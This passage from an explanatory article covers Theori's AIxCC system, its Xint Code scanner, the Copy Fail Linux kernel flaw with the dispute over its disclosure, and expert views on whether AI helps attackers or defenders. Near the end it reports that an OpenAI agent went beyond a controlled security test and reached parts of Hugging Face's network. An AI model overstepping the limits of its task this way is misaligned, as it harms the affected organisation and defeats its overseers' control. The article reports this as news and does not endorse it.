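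Fuzzing Brain's results strengthen the case for models. Its system used models for all PoV generation except ordinary parallel fuzzing, and it found several flaws that the researchers' fuzzer missed. It also came second to RoboDuck in Java PoVs. In C, however, conventional methods did very well. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing to find bugs and used models mostly to supply starting inputs. It earned 49.1 points for C PoVs, more than twice Theori's 22.7, although RoboDuck's stall and apparent trouble with Wireshark account for some of that gap.

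The results support using models somewhere in the search, especially for Java, but they cannot show that Theori was right to put models first. That would require an ablation, in which researchers rerun a system with one part removed and compare the results, and Zhang and colleagues did not perform one. It is also hard to credit a given PoV to one method, because the contest logs were incomplete and RoboDuck's agents and fuzzers shared inputs.

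Several of the study's authors had also competed against Theori. One of them, Kim, led Team Atlanta, and the fuzzer in the comparison came from that team's system. No author lists Theori as an affiliation, though the researchers consulted all seven teams and let each team review the parts about its own work.

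## Theori's work since the contest and Nighswander's views on attackers and defenders

Nighswander competed in both of DARPA's contests, and he thinks the second changed more than the first. In an episode of DARPA's podcast published on September 22, 2025, he called AIxCC "a massive change and a massive shift in what I think is possible." When his team ran RoboDuck on some of the planted problems, the system unexpectedly also found real security bugs that the software's maintainers did not know about. He said the team wanted to win, but its real goal was to find bugs that mattered outside the contest.

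The original Mayhem had already found thousands of real bugs in Debian. But the challenges in the AIxCC final came from projects that Google's service fuzzed continuously, so any bugs left in them had survived much automated searching. That makes Nighswander's surprise easier to understand, although he gave no count and named no bugs.

He did not say in that interview whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, or what it means for human researchers. His other public appearances that summer dealt mainly with engineering. His DEF CON talk in August was titled "'Robo Duck' Architecture," and the CTF Radiooo interview in July covered the system's design, testing and patching strategy. Theori's release of RoboDuck's code does not show what he thinks about giving such tools to everyone, because teams had to publish their systems to collect their prize money, according to Kathleen Fisher, who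 directed the DARPA office behind the contest.

The July interview shows how much risk Theori would accept in patching. By Trail of Bits' account, RoboDuck could submit up to two patches for unproven bugs for every patch backed by a PoV. Suppose it submitted one valid PoV, one good patch and two speculative patches that both failed. Half its submissions would be accurate, so it would lose only 6 percent of its points on that challenge, while a speculative patch that worked could earn up to six points. Submitting speculative patches was reasonable under DARPA's formula, but a volunteer maintainer who had to review the two bad ones might not think the risk was worth taking.

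### Xint Code

Theori now sells Xint Code, an AI tool that searches source code for vulnerabilities. It combines several models with software that coordinates their work, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Can Now Find Critical Software Vulnerabilities Faster Than Humans*, a March 2026 report on Theori's research. Theori's researchers found that such a system could scan millions of lines of code in less than a day.

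In April 2026, Theori described using Xint Code on CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language. Finding, confirming and fixing a critical flaw took less than 45 minutes of human work, though the whole job took hours.

The contest required RoboDuck to run without help, but users can give Xint Code a written hint, which Theori calls an operator prompt, before a scan. Theori's best-known discovery followed such a hint.

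### How Theori found Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw, present in the Linux kernel since 2017, that lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Im (2026) gave Theori's account of the discovery in *Copy Fail* and credited the original insight to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the company. Im does not mention Nighswander.

Lee had studied the relevant part of the kernel for kernelCTF, Google's program that rewards people for exploiting Linux. He realized that an ordinary program could pass data to the kernel's encryption code from files that the program could read but not change. He suspected that researchers had paid too little attention to how the kernel tracked where such data came from. Meanwhile, colleagues were using Xint Code to find critical flaws in Android drivers and in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, and wanted to try Linux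 next.

The operator prompt was only a few sentences long. It contained Lee's observation and an instruction for Xint Code to examine every part of the encryption code that an ordinary program could reach. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding. It also found other serious flaws, including a second one that could give a user more power over the machine than the system should allow.

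That hour does not include the time Lee had spent learning how the code worked. The prompt had also narrowed the search from the whole kernel to one subsystem and pointed to a suspicious interaction within it. CyberScoop therefore gave the software too much credit when it reported that Xint had discovered the flaw. But the software did more than confirm what Lee knew, because he had apparently not found the flaw before the scan, and nobody else had reported it in almost nine years.

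Theori would have to repeat the scan without the hint to measure how much the hint contributed, and Im describes no such test. The additional flaws suggest that Xint Code could find things Lee had not anticipated, but they came from the same guided scan. Im also gives no count of false alarms, so it is unclear how much work it took to check the results.

Copy Fail is a logic flaw, and in the AIxCC semifinal a system could earn points for a logic flaw only if the flaw set off a sanitizer. Xint Code's success with Copy Fail is therefore evidence of an ability that DARPA's scoring was poorly suited to measure.

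### From the fix to the user

Most people get Linux through a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, whose developers package the kernel with other software and send out updates. A fix in the main kernel protects few machines until distributions adopt it and users install it and restart their machines.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| March 23 | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel's security team | 0 |
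| March 25 | Developers propose and review patches | 2 |
| April 1 | The fix enters the main kernel | 9 |
| April 22 | The flaw receives its CVE number, a public identifier | 30 |
| April 29 | Theori publishes the flaw and a working exploit | 37 |
| May 12 | Distributions are still releasing repaired kernels | 50 |

The dates through April 29 come from Im, and the final entry from Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori's announcement, but some probably had not, since Im wrote on the day of publication that distributions "should ship the fix" through their normal updates.

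An attacker needs some access to a machine before using Copy Fail, but that access is often easy to get on shared systems. Customers of a hosting company may share one kernel, and so may automated jobs that test code submitted by strangers. Theori advised administrators to patch shared systems first and single-user workstations last, according to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)*.

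Within days, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. This shows how little time defenders had once Theori published a working exploit. Because anyone could use that exploit, the listing isn't evidence that AI had helped the attackers find anything.

### The dispute over disclosure

Critics objected that Theori had published the exploit while many users still had no update to install. Theori had told the kernel developers but apparently not the distributions, which share a private mailing list for such warnings. CyberScoop also described the announcement as full of bluster, with little technical detail. That may be true of the website Theori set up for the flaw, but Im's post explains the flaw at length. The post also promotes Xint Code, which led some critics to suspect that Theori had put publicity first.

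The kernel project's process contributed to the problem. The person who reports a flaw decides whether to tell the distributions, and the project recommends not telling them until a fix is ready. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, defended the security team's practice, saying the team had worked this way almost since it began in 2005. But the fix was ready by April 1, so Theori had four weeks in which it could have warned the distributions without going against the recommendation.

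It also matters what Theori told the kernel team. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, raised that question publicly on May 3 in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) and copied Lee on a follow-up message. If the team had received a working exploit in March, it had good reason to treat the flaw as urgent. If it had received only a description of the bug, it may not have realized how easily an attacker could use it.

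Theori's defense rests on the timeline that Im published under the heading of coordinated disclosure. Theori reported the flaw privately, waited for a fix and held back the exploit for another 28 days. But the timeline lists no contact with the distributions and includes no reason for choosing April 29.

Someone posting as marshray (2026) defended Theori more broadly, arguing that the developers had received more than five weeks' notice and that any attacker could have studied the faulty code since 2017. Marshray also saw little reason to think this flaw was special, since the Linux kernel gets about 488 CVEs a month. But with roughly 16 CVEs a day, a distribution can't easily tell which fixes are urgent, which is a good reason to warn it directly about a flaw with a reliable exploit.

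Telling more people about a flaw in advance increases the risk of a leak. In early May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, another flaw that gave users full control of Linux machines, before any distribution had a patch. Kim said someone had broken the agreed period of secrecy, according to an article in The Register that a reader excerpted on Schneier on Security. Warning the distributions about Copy Fail would have helped only if they had kept it private, though there was less to keep secret after April 1, because anyone could read the fix.

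### Whom AI helps more

Michael Brown, who led Trail of Bits' research on AI and security, made a larger claim than Nighswander in the same DARPA episode. He said that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker has to be right only once. People had long expected AI to give defenders the scale to make up for this, and he thought the contest had finally done so, at a price almost any organization could afford. Fisher put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. Trail of Bits also released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

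Perri Adams, who proposed AIxCC inside DARPA, has likewise argued on the podcast Security Conversations that the technology matters more for defense than for offense. Nighswander's published remarks partly support her argument. He said the systems could find important bugs before the software's maintainers did, but he did not say that defenders would have an advantage over attackers.

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency who now advises companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, expects attackers to benefit from AI first. At a conference in September 2025, he questioned whether defenders would use AI to find and patch everything in time. "We suck at patching," he said, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He thought that Google and other large companies might manage it, but that much of the technology in use would be harder to fix.

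Joyce (2026) renewed the argument in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave a small group of companies early access to repair their own products. Joyce welcomed this but pointed out that other software would get no such review, including business programs untouched for a decade and software on devices that would never receive another update. He expected adversaries to have similar abilities within about six to 18 months.

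In a talk at the RSA Conference in March 2026, Joyce described a Chinese state-backed group that had used Anthropic's Claude to carry out an operation, from mapping its targets to stealing their data. According to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), he thought attackers were using these techniques faster than defenders could absorb them, but that software should eventually become more secure as a result.

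AI also makes a slow patch rollout more dangerous. In AI Proving Ground Podcast's *Mythos And The Disappearing Patch Window*, Joyce described a test in which Anthropic asked its models to write an exploit for a known flaw in the Firefox browser. Mythos succeeded 178 times in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic's existing model succeeded about twice. A published fix can show an attacker where a flaw was, and a model this capable could then help write the exploit. The fix for Copy Fail was public for four weeks before Theori's announcement, so someone could have used it to build an exploit even if Theori had never released its own.

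Joyce is nevertheless optimistic about the long run, and he rejects the saying that Brown relied on. He argued that getting past the first barrier is only the start of an attack. The intruder must then find a way through a network that its owner knows better and can fill with internal barriers and decoys that raise an alarm. He expects AI to favor defenders eventually, after a dangerous period in which old systems remain in use and many organizations have not yet installed AI defenses. His disagreement with Brown is therefore mostly about how soon defenders can use the new tools.

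The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly forecasts that attackers are likely to gain in the near term and that defenders may gain later. But the effects can differ greatly among organizations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns those that depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install updates quickly. Health care is an extreme example. According to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said that patching a vulnerability in health care took an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most industries. Most of that delay would remain even if an AI system could write the patch in an hour.

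*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each. It concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Copy Fail bears on only one part of the question, how long it takes to protect the people exposed to a flaw after it is found. Developers proposed patches within two days and had a fix in the main kernel within nine, but distributions were still releasing it on day 50. If an AI system had written a perfect patch instantly, it would have saved at most nine of those days.

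Automated patching could matter more if AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. By DARPA's count, the AIxCC finalists patched 11 of the 12 zero-days they found in Java but none of the six they found in C, the language most of the Linux kernel is written in. DARPA set aside $1.4 million after the final to reward teams for getting their systems used on critical infrastructure software, with up to $200,000 for each finalist.

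Theori's marketing now stresses repair as well. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly went beyond a controlled security test and reached parts of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jamison's *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that Joyce called the incident a "watershed moment." Xint's *One Month On Since the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) argues that AI has cut the cost of finding and exploiting flaws to almost nothing, so the outcome depends on how quickly and safely defenders can verify and fix them. Theori sells a product for that purpose, but the argument fits what happened after Copy Fail. Xint recommends that AI agents find and check flaws while people approve the final patches. A bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect, whereas a failed exploit usually does an attacker little harm,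 so attackers can skip the approval step.

Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable versions of the Linux kernel, proposed another way to reduce the delay after Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. His "Killswitch" would let administrators turn off a vulnerable kernel function on a running machine while they waited for a repaired kernel, according to another Register article excerpted on Schneier on Security. Any program that needed the function would stop working properly, so administrators would have to weigh that disruption against the risk of leaving the function on.
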